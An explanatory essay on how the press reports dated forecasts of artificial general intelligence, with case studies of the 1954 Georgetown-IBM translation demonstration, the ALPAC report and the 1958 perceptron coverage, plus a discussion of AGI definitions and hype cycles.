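# News coverage of predictions of imminent AGI, and what happens when the deadlines pass

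## How a forecast becomes news and what counts as its failure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Scientists and company founders have forecast machines of roughly this kind since the 1950s, decades before the term came into use. News organisations have reported many of these forecasts, often with dates, and many of those dates have passed. People often complain that the press prints such forecasts and never revisits them. Testing this complaint requires knowing what a given forecaster predicted, what would have fulfilled the prediction, and what a newsroom could have published afterwards.

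### Two definitions and one date

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead use a psychological definition, under which an AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on about a century of human test results. They divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and count 100% as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it learns from recent experience.

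Suppose an executive forecasts "AGI by the end of 2027". On 31 December 2027 the best system does most paid work better than the people who used to do it, but it still can't store new memories, so engineers feed it notes on its earlier sessions. The forecast came true by the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it failed by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, under which the system can score at most 90%. A different system could earn full marks on all ten of their abilities, and so count as AGI by their definition, but fall short of OpenAI's because it knows too little surgery or tax law to replace the people who practise them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how; they describe their subject as human-level AI and do not address the economy. The executive never supplied a resolution criterion, meaning the observation that would settle whether the forecast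 came true.

The charter's wording is too vague to apply as it stands. "Most" work might mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable also depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. According to Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a different test, whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That is much easier to check, but its connection to intelligence is unclear.

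In mid-2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and, on a separate question, November 2030 for the first "general" one. The weaker question requires a system to complete a short list of tasks, including passing a certain kind of Turing test (a judge tries to tell the machine from a person by conversation), doing well on a school mathematics exam and learning an old Atari game from limited play. Forecasters who answer it are predicting when a system will complete those tasks, which may not amount to AGI.

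This became a live dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Astra had just done so well on, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Bauschard (2026) pointed out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a commentary on education, that OpenAI had made no formal declaration and that nobody had yet shown Astra to be superior at most economically valuable work. Others had claimed years earlier that AGI already existed. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things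 nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone who had forecast AGI for 2023 could therefore cite Norvig, and someone who had forecast it for 2026 could cite Huang, while a sceptic could dispute both claims.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried to sort such verdicts systematically by testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems qualified only under a definition based on task performance. They did not qualify under definitions based on psychological profile or on the efficiency of learning new skills, and economic definitions, including OpenAI's, could not be applied without evidence of machines replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise doesn't settle anything about Astra. It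 does add a third possible result, in which a forecast is neither met nor missed on the day of its deadline because nobody has collected the evidence its definition requires. The psychological definition has the same problem in practice, since the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives no score for any model newer than GPT-5.

### Forecasts, demonstrations and scenarios

A dated forecast is a public statement that something will happen by a stated time. News stories often mix it with two other things that have to be judged differently.

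A demonstration of a working system is evidence about the present, on one task and under conditions somebody chose. It may be misleading, but it makes no prediction that could miss a deadline. Astra's best-known result came from ARC-AGI-3, which tests a model in unfamiliar environments without telling it the rules. The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an essay on what would count as AGI really arriving, noted that Astra had two scores on this test. It got 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software around the model, which let it keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. On AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures, it got 41.4%. All three scores describe Astra's performance in September 2026. Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. That is a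 forecast, though a loose one, since it concerns what people will later say.

The other is the scenario, a story of how events might unfold, often with specific months and years, which the author offers as one path among several. An author can publish a scenario while thinking most of its details unlikely. To grade one fairly, a critic has to identify the statements the author committed to and any probabilities the author gave. A headline writer can present a scenario as a prediction its author never made, and an author whose prediction has failed can claim it was only a scenario.

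### What a newsroom checks

Many forecasts of AGI reach the public as attributed forecasts, in which the story reports what a named person said without judging whether it is likely. Ordinary fact-checking suits this form well. The reporter confirms that the person said or wrote these words, that the quotation is accurate and in context, and that the speaker holds the job the story gives them. An editor can check the same points against the recording. These checks don't assess how likely the forecast is to come true. The sentence "the founder says AGI will arrive by 2027" becomes true when the founder says it, and it will still be true in 2028 even if AGI hasn't arrived. Newsrooms normally publish corrections for their own errors, so they have nothing to correct when an accurately reported forecast fails.

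The Astra briefing is an example of a statement passing from one outlet to another in this way. Frederic Lardinois reported it for the technology site The New Stack, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quoted him at length. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote that Brockman had "reportedly" told major outlets about the new era. A careful reader can trace each report back to Brockman. Lardinois also reported that when someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which left no claim to check later.

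Even a story that quotes a definition accurately can go on to change it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter word for word, then told readers that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people, which is a different and vaguer goal. OpenAI has used both definitions, though. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

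Headlines also leave out qualifications. On 6 September 2026, the Chinese trade publication 钛媒体 ran an article titled *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year"). According to the article's summary, OpenAI executives said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and that they expected to have an internal AGI system before the end of 2026. Outsiders may never get to examine an internal system, so although the deadline is clear, it is not obvious who apart from OpenAI could say on 31 December 2026 whether the forecast had come true.

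A reporter can seek outside opinions on a forecast as well as attribute it. Information Age put Brockman's claim to Johnson and to Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who offered to eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Outside opinions matter because Brockman is an invested source, a person who is developing or selling the system under discussion, and Huang, whose company supplies OpenAI with chips, is close to being one. But getting a second opinion at publication doesn't commit the reporter to revisiting the forecast at its deadline.

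### Hype, the hype cycle and AI winter

Critics of AGI forecasts often call them hype, usually meaning that they are exaggerated. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) use a stricter test, based on work by the innovation researchers Ruef and Markard. The coverage must use inflated language, such as talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, superlatives and very high expectations, and media attention must also rise. Both conditions are required, so a surge of soberly worded articles doesn't qualify. The rise is relative, so fifty articles a year can be enough if there used to be far fewer. Vicsek and colleagues reserve the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the topic also takes up a substantial share of all news.

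Whether coverage meets the attention half of the test depends on which year it is compared with. Vicsek and colleagues studied American newspaper coverage from mid-2021 to mid-2022, when there were fewer articles on AI than in 2019 but many more than in the early 2010s. They call its classification ambiguous by the attention criterion. Neither half of the test depends on whether the expectations were correct, so a forecast can be part of a hype and still come true on time.

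The best-known account of what follows hype comes from Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on buying technology. Jackie Fenn, then a new analyst at the firm, drew it in 1995 as a curve of expectations over time. A trigger, such as a new invention, starts a steep climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". Expectations then drop into a "trough of disillusionment", recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as users learn what the technology is good for, and level out on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner publishes new versions every year, with technologies marked as dots along the curve. Its analysts place the dots using their judgement and much debate.

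Sociologists who study technological expectations have several objections to the hype cycle. Its curve often doesn't fit the data. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that didn't match the model. Attention can peak more than once: newspaper coverage of AI peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues report that critics call the curve a folk theory that oversimplifies how technologies develop. A single curve also can't show rival expectations held at the same time. In the first week of September 2026, Huang thought AGI had arrived and Walsh thought it almost certainly hadn't.

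The most important objection for judging forecasts is that expectations change what happens. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that ventures in science and technology get much of their momentum from promises about the future, especially before there is a product whose usefulness anyone can check. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, write of the "performative force" of expectations. Investors or a ministry who believe a forecast pay for laboratories and staff, researchers move into the field because that is where the jobs are, and the technology arrives sooner than it otherwise would have, or at least many more people try to build it. A project summary from FWF, the Austrian science fund, adds that shared expectations help people justify how they allocate resources. In the case of AI, Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study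 the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, observes that trillions of dollars of investment both require hype and cause it to compound.

A forecast of AGI, unlike a weather forecast, may affect what it predicts. It may come true partly because it attracted money, and if it is wrong, the money may have arrived years before anyone could know that. Disappointment does not always undo the effect. Expectations for stationary fuel cells, which were meant to supply buildings with heat and power, peaked in 2001 and then fell sharply, but development continued much as before.

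An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall after disappointed expectations. The field has had more than one. Musser describes the winter of the 1990s as a low point in a long series of booms and busts. During that winter, a small group of researchers took up the cause of AGI. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people who talked of building real thinking machines were seen as cranks. A dip in news coverage or a single failed forecast isn't enough to make a winter. In the early 2020s, shortly before ChatGPT, some commentators thought a new winter might be starting. Their forecast should be judged by the same standards as forecasts of AGI.

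### Four steps of follow-up

A follow-up is a later report on whether a published forecast came true. Follow-ups vary in thoroughness, and a four-step scale covers the range. In an invented example, a newspaper reports on 2 March 2020 that the founder of a software company expects computers to do "most office work by the end of 2023". On 31 December 2023, office workers still do most of that work.

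| Step | What the newspaper does after the deadline | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silence | It publishes nothing more on the subject | The founder and the forecast never appear in the paper again |
| 2. A later story that ignores the forecast | It returns to the subject or the person and leaves the old date out | On 12 February 2024 it covers the founder's new product and a new target of 2027 |
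| 3. A retrospective that names the forecast | It tells readers what the person predicted and how it turned out | On 16 June 2024 a feature on office life quotes the 2020 forecast and reports that it failed |
| 4. An update attached to the original report | It adds the outcome to the page where the forecast first appeared | On 8 January 2024 an editor puts a dated note above the story of March 2020 |

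The order reflects how easily a reader of the first story can find out what happened. Someone who finds the 2020 article through a search engine in 2025 will learn the outcome at step 4. At step 3, they will learn it only if they also find the feature. Step 2 may leave readers worse off than no follow-up at all, because it publishes the founder's new date without mentioning the old one. Forecasters often move deadlines this way, repeating a forecast with a later date once the first has passed or is near.

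If a newspaper takes several of these steps, the highest one counts. Silence is the hardest to establish because an archive search can miss a story, so a researcher can usually report only that no follow-up was found. The same scale applies to forecasts that came true and to forecasts that AI would stall.

Some publishers already do step 4 routinely. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), a page about a well-known set of visual puzzles, shows both the forecast and the result. The median of only four forecasts was July 2026, about a year and a half after the question resolved on 20 December 2024. Companies can also annotate old pages. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI added a note about its legal structure to the top of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, warning readers that some of the text was out of date.

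Five questions bring out what happened to a published forecast, and they are the same for every case from 1954 to 2026:

1. Who predicted what, and by when?
2. How did news organisations report it?
3. What had happened by the deadline?
4. Who reported the outcome?
5. What happened later?

The first requires the original wording, because later retellings tend to make a vague date more precise or drop a condition. The fourth covers more than the outlet that ran the first story, since a rival paper, a historian or a blogger may have done the checking. The fifth covers what happened after the deadline, because some of the things people promised too early did arrive, ten or fifty years after the published date.

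## Machine translation promised within five years, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954 a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of scientists, government officials and reporters. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who had started the project, predicted that machines might be translating important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. His prediction covered only one intellectual skill, not AGI, although newspapers called the computer a "robot brain". It is a good first case because it had a date, much of the press coverage survives, and a government committee later examined what the research had produced.

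Dostert had been General Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to the field's first conference in 1952 as a sceptic and came away convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. He took the idea to IBM's founder, Thomas Watson, an old friend. IBM supplied its new 701 computer and a programmer, Peter Sheridan, while Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin worked out the language rules. Dostert wanted research money and IBM was selling computers, so reporters' sources on both sides had a stake in the project.

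### A dictionary made for its sentences

The team chose the sentences in advance and built a dictionary with only the vocabulary they required. Its 250 entries were whole Russian words, stems or endings. Six rules governed word order and the choice between meanings. Most of the sentences concerned chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "They produce starch out of potatoes". The others dealt with politics, law, military affairs and similar subjects. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto cards in Latin letters, and a printer typed out the English.

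Several reporters explained how the program chose between "angle" and "coal" for the stem *ugl-*. Each dictionary entry had numerical codes attached, and these are the ones that mattered:

| Entry | First English meaning | Second English meaning | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ugl-* | coal | angle | 121 | none |
| *-a* | of | (nothing) | 131 | 222 |
| *-ya* | of | (nothing) | 131 | 221 |

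If the Russian sentence contains *ugla*, the program finds no entry for the whole word and splits it into *ugl-* and *-a*. Code 121 on the stem makes the program check the second code of the next item. If that code is 221, the program picks the stem's first meaning, "coal", and if it is 222, the second, "angle". The ending *-a* has 222, so the program picks "angle". Code 131 on the ending then makes it put "of" before the noun, giving "of angle". If the word is *uglya*, the ending *-ya* has 221, so the result is "of coal".

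A Russian reader would see no ambiguity here, because "angle" and "coal" are separate words in Russian and the forms *ugla* and *uglya* are spelled differently. The problem arose only because Garvin had cut both words down to the same stem. The program solved it by checking the next few letters, which required no knowledge of the sentence's subject matter.

The codes were also too crude for a larger vocabulary. Code 222 on *-a* affected every stem marked 121, not just *ugl-*. In the part of the dictionary that Garvin published in 1967, the stem *vopros-* has "question" as its first meaning and "questions" as its second. The demonstration used the plural form *voprosov*, whose ending also has 222, and the English was correct. But *voprosa*, which means "of a question", would have been translated as "of questions". Adding more words to the dictionary would have kept causing such clashes.

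Verbs caused worse trouble. The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the program chose between these two by checking a code on the preceding word. Garvin gave the name Vladimir the code for "appears", which suited the sentence "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". Russians also use the verb to say that somebody is a director, but the program would have translated it as "appears" in any such sentence about Vladimir.

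The program had no categories such as noun and verb. It allowed at most two English meanings for each entry and made its choices by looking at nearby items. The sample contained no questions, no negatives and no sentences with more than one clause. Dostert estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or about seventeen times the rules for eighty times the vocabulary, but the demonstration did not test this. Garvin later argued that the program could have translated any sentence of the right form once someone had added the words. Hutchins accepts this for chemistry sentences that followed the sample's patterns, but not for the general sentences, whose codes Garvin had designed for the demonstration.

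### From press release to newspaper

The forecast reached newspapers through an IBM press release, *701 Translator* (1954). It quotes Dostert as predicting that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". This puts the deadline between January 1957 and January 1959. Dostert didn't say which areas were important, how many languages he meant or how good the translations had to be. He did add that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.

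Some publications copied IBM's press release. The Jamestown Post-Journal's *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954) reproduced it almost word for word under new subheadings and didn't tell readers that IBM had written it, so the company's verdict on its own demonstration, "an unqualified success", appeared to be the newspaper's. The Post-Journal also cut the last few paragraphs, including IBM's remark that even this small sample had needed two and a half times as many computer instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight. That comparison was the release's best clue to how hard translation would be, but very few reporters used it. *Electronic Translation* (1954), another near-copy in the Journal of the Franklin Institute, did include it. As late as May, Canadian Machinery and Manufacturing News (1954) printed Dostert's forecast in IBM's words.

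Reporters with bylines also borrowed from the press release. In *Robot translates nimbly*, a report for the Christian Science Monitor, Kenny (1954) mixed sentences from the release with livelier ones of his own. He wrote that IBM and Georgetown expected "brains" to be translating all languages "with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years, a much bolder claim than the one he then quoted from Dostert. Gabbett (1954), in *'Robot Brain' Translates Russian into King's English*, credited the machine with superhuman speed and precision. Of the two speeds IBM had supplied, he reported the printer's two and a half lines per second and left out the six or seven seconds needed for a full sentence.

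The choice of examples made the system look more general than it was. Although most of the demonstration was about chemistry, nearly every newspaper quoted the same three sentences from the release, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" and one about international understanding. A lay reader could judge these more easily than a line about saltpetre. But they were also among the sentences with codes tailored to them, so reporters were showing readers the part of the system least likely to develop into something useful. Hutchins found only twelve of the sixty-odd sentences in all the contemporary coverage.

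The press did print caveats. Almost every report mentioned the 250-word limit, and the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic brain may be near as translator* (1954) put it in the subheading. Kenny and Gabbett both included Dostert's warning about the Russian book. Several reports repeated his description of the experiment as a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. The comparison presented the system as primitive, but it also suggested that far more capable ones would follow. Ubell (1954), in *It's all done by machine*, told readers of the New York Herald Tribune that the computer had broken down twice during the demonstration. Newsweek's *The Bilingual Machine* (1954) came closest to the main weakness when it remarked that a $500,000 machine was being used on "selected sentences". But reporters did not explain that the codes would stop working as the vocabulary grew,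 so a reader who learned of the 250-word limit would naturally assume that the machine needed more words.

Plumb (1954) wrote in a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. He also reported an IBM manager's estimate that its memory could hold about a million. A month later, The Globe and Mail ran a United Press story as *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954). The story reported that Sheridan, who had programmed the 701, thought it could handle only about 500 words and that further work would need another computer.

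Accounts of the deadline varied even more. Most reports that gave a deadline used some version of "three to five years", but they applied it to different achievements. The Financial Times' *The Electronic Translator* (1954) named a calendar year.

| Source | What was supposed to arrive | By when |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Kenny, Gabbett | Electronic translation in important areas of several languages | Three to five years |
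| Plumb | A computer designed for translation, and a finished set of language rules | Three to five years |
| Ubell, Newsweek | Machines that read printed Russian, so that nobody has to punch cards | Possibly three to five years |
| The Globe and Mail | A machine that translates a whole Russian book at a glance | Three to five years, if scientists started at once |
| Financial Times | A multilingual translator for business people and scientists | 1958 |

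Dostert and his colleagues may have said all of these things, since they took questions as well as issuing a release. But the differences were large for a reader, since a machine could read print without being able to translate anything. The Globe and Mail's headline also dropped Sheridan's condition that work begin immediately. Ubell wrote that the machine would eventually cope with "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", picking the right senses of "taxied" and "apron". Hutchins found this prediction in no other newspaper and thinks Ubell probably made it up.

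Doubts appeared within a week, mostly on the opinion pages. In a 13 January editorial, the Christian Science Monitor pointed out that 250 words was far short of the several hundred thousand in a language, and wondered whether the translations might be as stiff as the starch in one of the sample sentences. After the New York Herald Tribune (1954) compared a perfected translating machine to Gutenberg's movable type, the linguist Mario Pei wrote in to protest. In *A Word on Languages*, Pei (1954) complained of "paeans of praise" for a gadget that showed promise with very simple sentences of half a dozen words. Pei was right about the praise, but he had his own cause, teaching a constructed language such as Esperanto in every elementary school. Plumb, Kenny, Ubell and Gabbett had quoted no linguist from outside the project.

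### What other researchers objected to

A few groups were already working on machine translation, and many of their members first learned of Dostert's project from the newspapers. According to Hutchins, they disliked the use of the press to announce research and thought it wrong to exhibit a system that was not even a prototype. They also suspected that some of the "translations" were complete sentences that the computer had fetched from its memory.

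Georgetown researchers always denied that the demonstration was a fraud, and the surviving details mostly support them. The program did look up the pieces of each sentence and assemble the English by rule. But if someone designs the codes to produce one particular sentence, the result is little better evidence that the program can translate than a stored sentence would be. Suspicion continued after the experiment, and a former Georgetown researcher, Ariadne Lukjanow, probably added to it in 1961, when she showed excellent translations from *Pravda* at a conference in England while her group refused to try any other Russian text.

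The publicity also did some good. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded a journal, *Mechanical Translation*, in 1954, partly because the Georgetown news had shown how little research groups knew of one another's work. The linguist Jacob Ornstein warned in *Science* in 1955 that enthusiastic coverage had left the impression that the main problems were solved. Hutchins found almost no other warnings like this in publications for general readers.

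### The money arrives and the deadline passes

Official support for Georgetown after the demonstration began only in June 1956, with a grant from the National Science Foundation, according to Hutchins (2004) in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The money actually came from the Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's. Georgetown received about $400,000 over three years at first, and nearly $1.5 million later.

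Soviet scientists had meanwhile read about the demonstration and started their own programme, and by early 1956 a Moscow institute had a prototype with about a thousand words in each language. At the time, this Soviet interest seemed to have prompted the American grant. If so, the publicity of 1954 helped create the foreign competition that then helped Dostert get funding for his research. Even with the grant, the forecast didn't come true on time.

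With the money, Georgetown hired more than twenty researchers, who studied the coding from the 1954 experiment for a few months and then abandoned it. By January 1957, the early end of Dostert's forecast range, four groups at the university were pursuing four different methods. Dostert had forecast working translation, but in *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (1957) he told a conference that the field had become widespread and scientifically respectable, which was a fair description of the research.

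On any ordinary reading, the forecast was still unfulfilled in January 1959. It was also unfulfilled by mid-1961, the later deadline that applies if Sheridan's condition that work begin at once is taken to mean that the five years started with the grant of June 1956. Euratom, the European atomic energy body, installed a Georgetown system in 1963, and its output was still poor enough for a government committee to use it as evidence against the whole field.

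### The ALPAC report

That committee was the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. It first met in April 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been paying for the research. Its report, *Language and Machines*, came out in November 1966.

The committee spent much of the report questioning whether the government needed machine translation. It found that English was already the main language of science, and that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in a familiar field in 200 hours or less. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The committee judged unedited machine output mostly decipherable but sometimes wrong, and "slow and painful reading". It was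 cheap, but paying people to correct it made it more expensive than many satisfactory human translations. The committee saw no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and advised the government to support computational linguistics as a science instead.

The committee put federal spending on the field at $20 million. Hutchins (1996) gives a lower estimate. By the committee's figures, the CIA had given Georgetown University's project about $1.3 million directly and $305,000 through the National Science Foundation, which had added $106,600 of its own. The project's director, R. Ross Macdonald, disputed this, saying that the $106,600 also came from the CIA.

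Hutchins objects mainly to a comparison in the report. The committee set sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside a text that the later Georgetown system had translated at Euratom. The 1954 sentences needed no correction and the later text needed a lot, so ten years of work seemed to have made the translations worse, which became an argument for cutting funding. But Dostert had staged the demonstration to attract funding, and Garvin had written its rules to fit those sentences, whereas the later system had to translate whatever its users gave it. Hutchins calls the first system a "showcase" and argues that the committee mistook it for a standard of quality.

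Hutchins is right about the comparison, and Pierce had reason to know better. In a statement printed at the front of the report, he wrote that small-scale experiments with language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past". But the committee's findings on cost, readability and the supply of translators did not depend on the 1954 sentences, and neither did the conclusion that nobody had achieved what Dostert forecast.

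### Who remembered the forecast

No known newspaper story compared ALPAC's findings with the promise of 1954. One may exist, since Titus (1967) wrote in a computing journal that the report had produced enough bad publicity to make the field's future uncertain. On the available evidence, none of the newspapers that had printed "three to five years" later told readers how the prediction had turned out.

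The fullest surviving press account is a news story in *Science*. Nelson (1967) summarised the committee's findings and interviewed its critics, but did not mention the 1954 demonstration. Macdonald admitted to him that exaggerated claims had soured many people on machine translation, then forecast "freely usable machine translation" in four or five years, possibly sooner. Dostert had made much the same forecast on behalf of the same university thirteen years earlier. The story gave the new deadline, which fell in 1971 or 1972, but left out the old one, which puts it at step 2 on the four-step scale of follow-up. Nelson did report the committee's pessimism alongside the new forecast, and most readers in 1954 had not been given a similar caution.

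Nelson also found satisfied users at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited machine translations from Russian for two years. The translations cost no less than human ones but arrived much faster. A manager there said that "no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". Judged leniently, this might count as electronic translation in one functional area of one language, several years after the predicted date.

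The government's own committee and, decades later, Hutchins did most of the reporting on the outcome. Magazines returned to the story on anniversaries. For example, The Paris Review's *Amazing Robot Brain Translates Russian* (2015) revisited the "giant brain" headlines 61 years to the day after the demonstration.

### Machine translation after 1966

Research continued after the ALPAC report, although writers often describe the loss of funding as a forerunner of the AI winters. American agencies had been cutting their budgets for several years before the report. Hutchins records that work went on at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Systems limited to one narrow kind of text, such as weather reports, eventually produced translations that needed no correction.

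Machine translation of ordinary text came later and by a different method. From around 1990, researchers increasingly built programs that learned from large collections of human translations, so nobody had to write a code for each word ending. Google opened its free translation service in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. Something like the multilingual translator the Financial Times had hoped for by 1958 was therefore in general use about half a century late. For the demonstration's 58th anniversary, the trade magazine CIO noted that anyone could type the 1954 sentences into Google Translate on a phone and get the English in about ten seconds, roughly as long as the 701 had taken.

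## Reports of human-like machines: the perceptron in 1958 and Life magazine in 1970

On 7 July 1958, the US Navy invited reporters in Washington to watch a computer learn. The Weather Bureau's IBM 704 was simulating the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. The next day The New York Times printed a dispatch from the news agency United Press International (UPI). According to its first sentence, the Navy expected the computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

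Twelve years later, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Writers on AI hype now regularly cite both reports. In each case, it takes some work to establish who exaggerated.

The Times printed the UPI dispatch on page 25. Some retellings wrongly place it on the front page, which makes the editors seem more impressed than they were. Visionary Marketing (2024), a business blog, credits the story to a Times journalist, although it was agency copy.

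### How the perceptron learned

A perceptron has a retina of light-sensitive points, randomly connected to "association units". In the simplest design, these units form two groups, one supporting the answer 1 and the other the answer 0. An image switches on some units in each group, and the machine adds up their strengths and gives the answer of the group with the larger total. The active units then gain strength, and those in the winning group gain it faster.

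Suppose a square switches on ten units in each group, all with a strength of 1.0. The totals tie, so chance or the experimenter picks the answer 1. If the ten winning units then rise to 1.2 and the ten losing ones only to 1.1, the same square will next time produce totals of 12 and 11, and the answer will be 1 again. A square in a slightly different place switches on many of the same units, so it will probably get the same answer even though the machine has not been shown it before.

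In Washington, Rosenblatt fed the IBM 704 computer a series of cards with squares marked on the left or right. For the first fifty trials it did not distinguish between them. Then it began to register one letter for left-hand cards and another for right-hand cards. The machine had really learned, since nobody had programmed the rule, but the task was very easy because marks on the left and right fall on entirely different parts of the retina.

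Telling squares from circles in any position is harder. In an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 units in each group would do this correctly 85% of the time after seeing 100 examples of each shape. With 500 units in each group and unlimited training, its accuracy would approach 99.8%. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 had confirmed the main predictions of this part of the theory.

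He wanted a machine that could learn without a teacher, but he had less evidence that this would work. If nobody supplied the right answers, his first design ended up giving the same response to everything. He then found a proof that a perceptron whose units gradually lost strength would sort its surroundings into meaningful classes by itself. In the summer of 1958 he had only just started simulating this version. His fuller statement of the theorem, published that October, described what would happen "as time goes to infinity". It was still unknown whether a real machine would do this in a useful amount of time.

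### Who exaggerated

Rosenblatt's magazine article lets readers separate his claims from those that others added. It doesn't contain reporters' most extravagant phrases, but it does contain much of what else they reported.

| What newspaper readers learned in July 1958 | What Rosenblatt wrote that summer |
|---|---|
| The machine will identify its surroundings without human training or control | The same, in almost the same words |
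| The first working model will be ready in about a year | The same |
| It will read and write | "In principle" it can read print and handwriting |
| Later models will translate speech into another language | A possibility, one stage beyond what now seems attainable |
| Perceptrons might explore the planets | A possibility, as a "robot passenger" |
| It will walk, reproduce itself and be conscious | Nothing |

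The claim in the first row has the weakest evidence. UPI attributed it to the Navy, but the wording is so close to Rosenblatt's that the Navy had probably taken it from him or his laboratory. He also opened his article by announcing that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine". He cautioned at the end that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that practical applications should not be expected soon.

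UPI's dispatch shows how the claim in the last row grew. Further down, the agency reported Rosenblatt as saying that it would be possible in principle to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and would be conscious of their existence. That was a philosophical opinion with no date attached, but in the first sentence UPI presented it as something the Navy expected of this particular computer, and most readers would have taken it as a plan.

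The idea of self-reproducing machines was already circulating in the Navy's research office. The branch that paid for the perceptron also supported a University of Michigan group studying the logic of automata. That same month, the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1958) described the group's work, including John von Neumann's thought experiment about a machine that moves among floating spare parts and assembles a copy of itself. The magazine presented this as a point of mathematics and logic. There is no sign that UPI's reporter had read it, but a naval official or Rosenblatt could easily have mentioned the idea.

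The Navy also exaggerated. On 13 July the Times ran a second story, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", in which naval officers said that they hesitated to call the device a machine because it was so much like a "human being without life". Rosenblatt gave naval officers and scientists a more careful account than newspaper readers got. *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (Rosenblatt, 1958), the version of his article that the Navy's magazine published in October, said that the perceptron "exists only in concept". Its opening no longer announced an imminent birth, and Rosenblatt now hoped to see a model "within the reasonably near future" instead of scheduling its completion within a year. He listed possible uses after remarking that it was "fun to speculate". *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), in the journal *Psychological Review*, presented the work as a theory of a "hypothetical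 nervous system".

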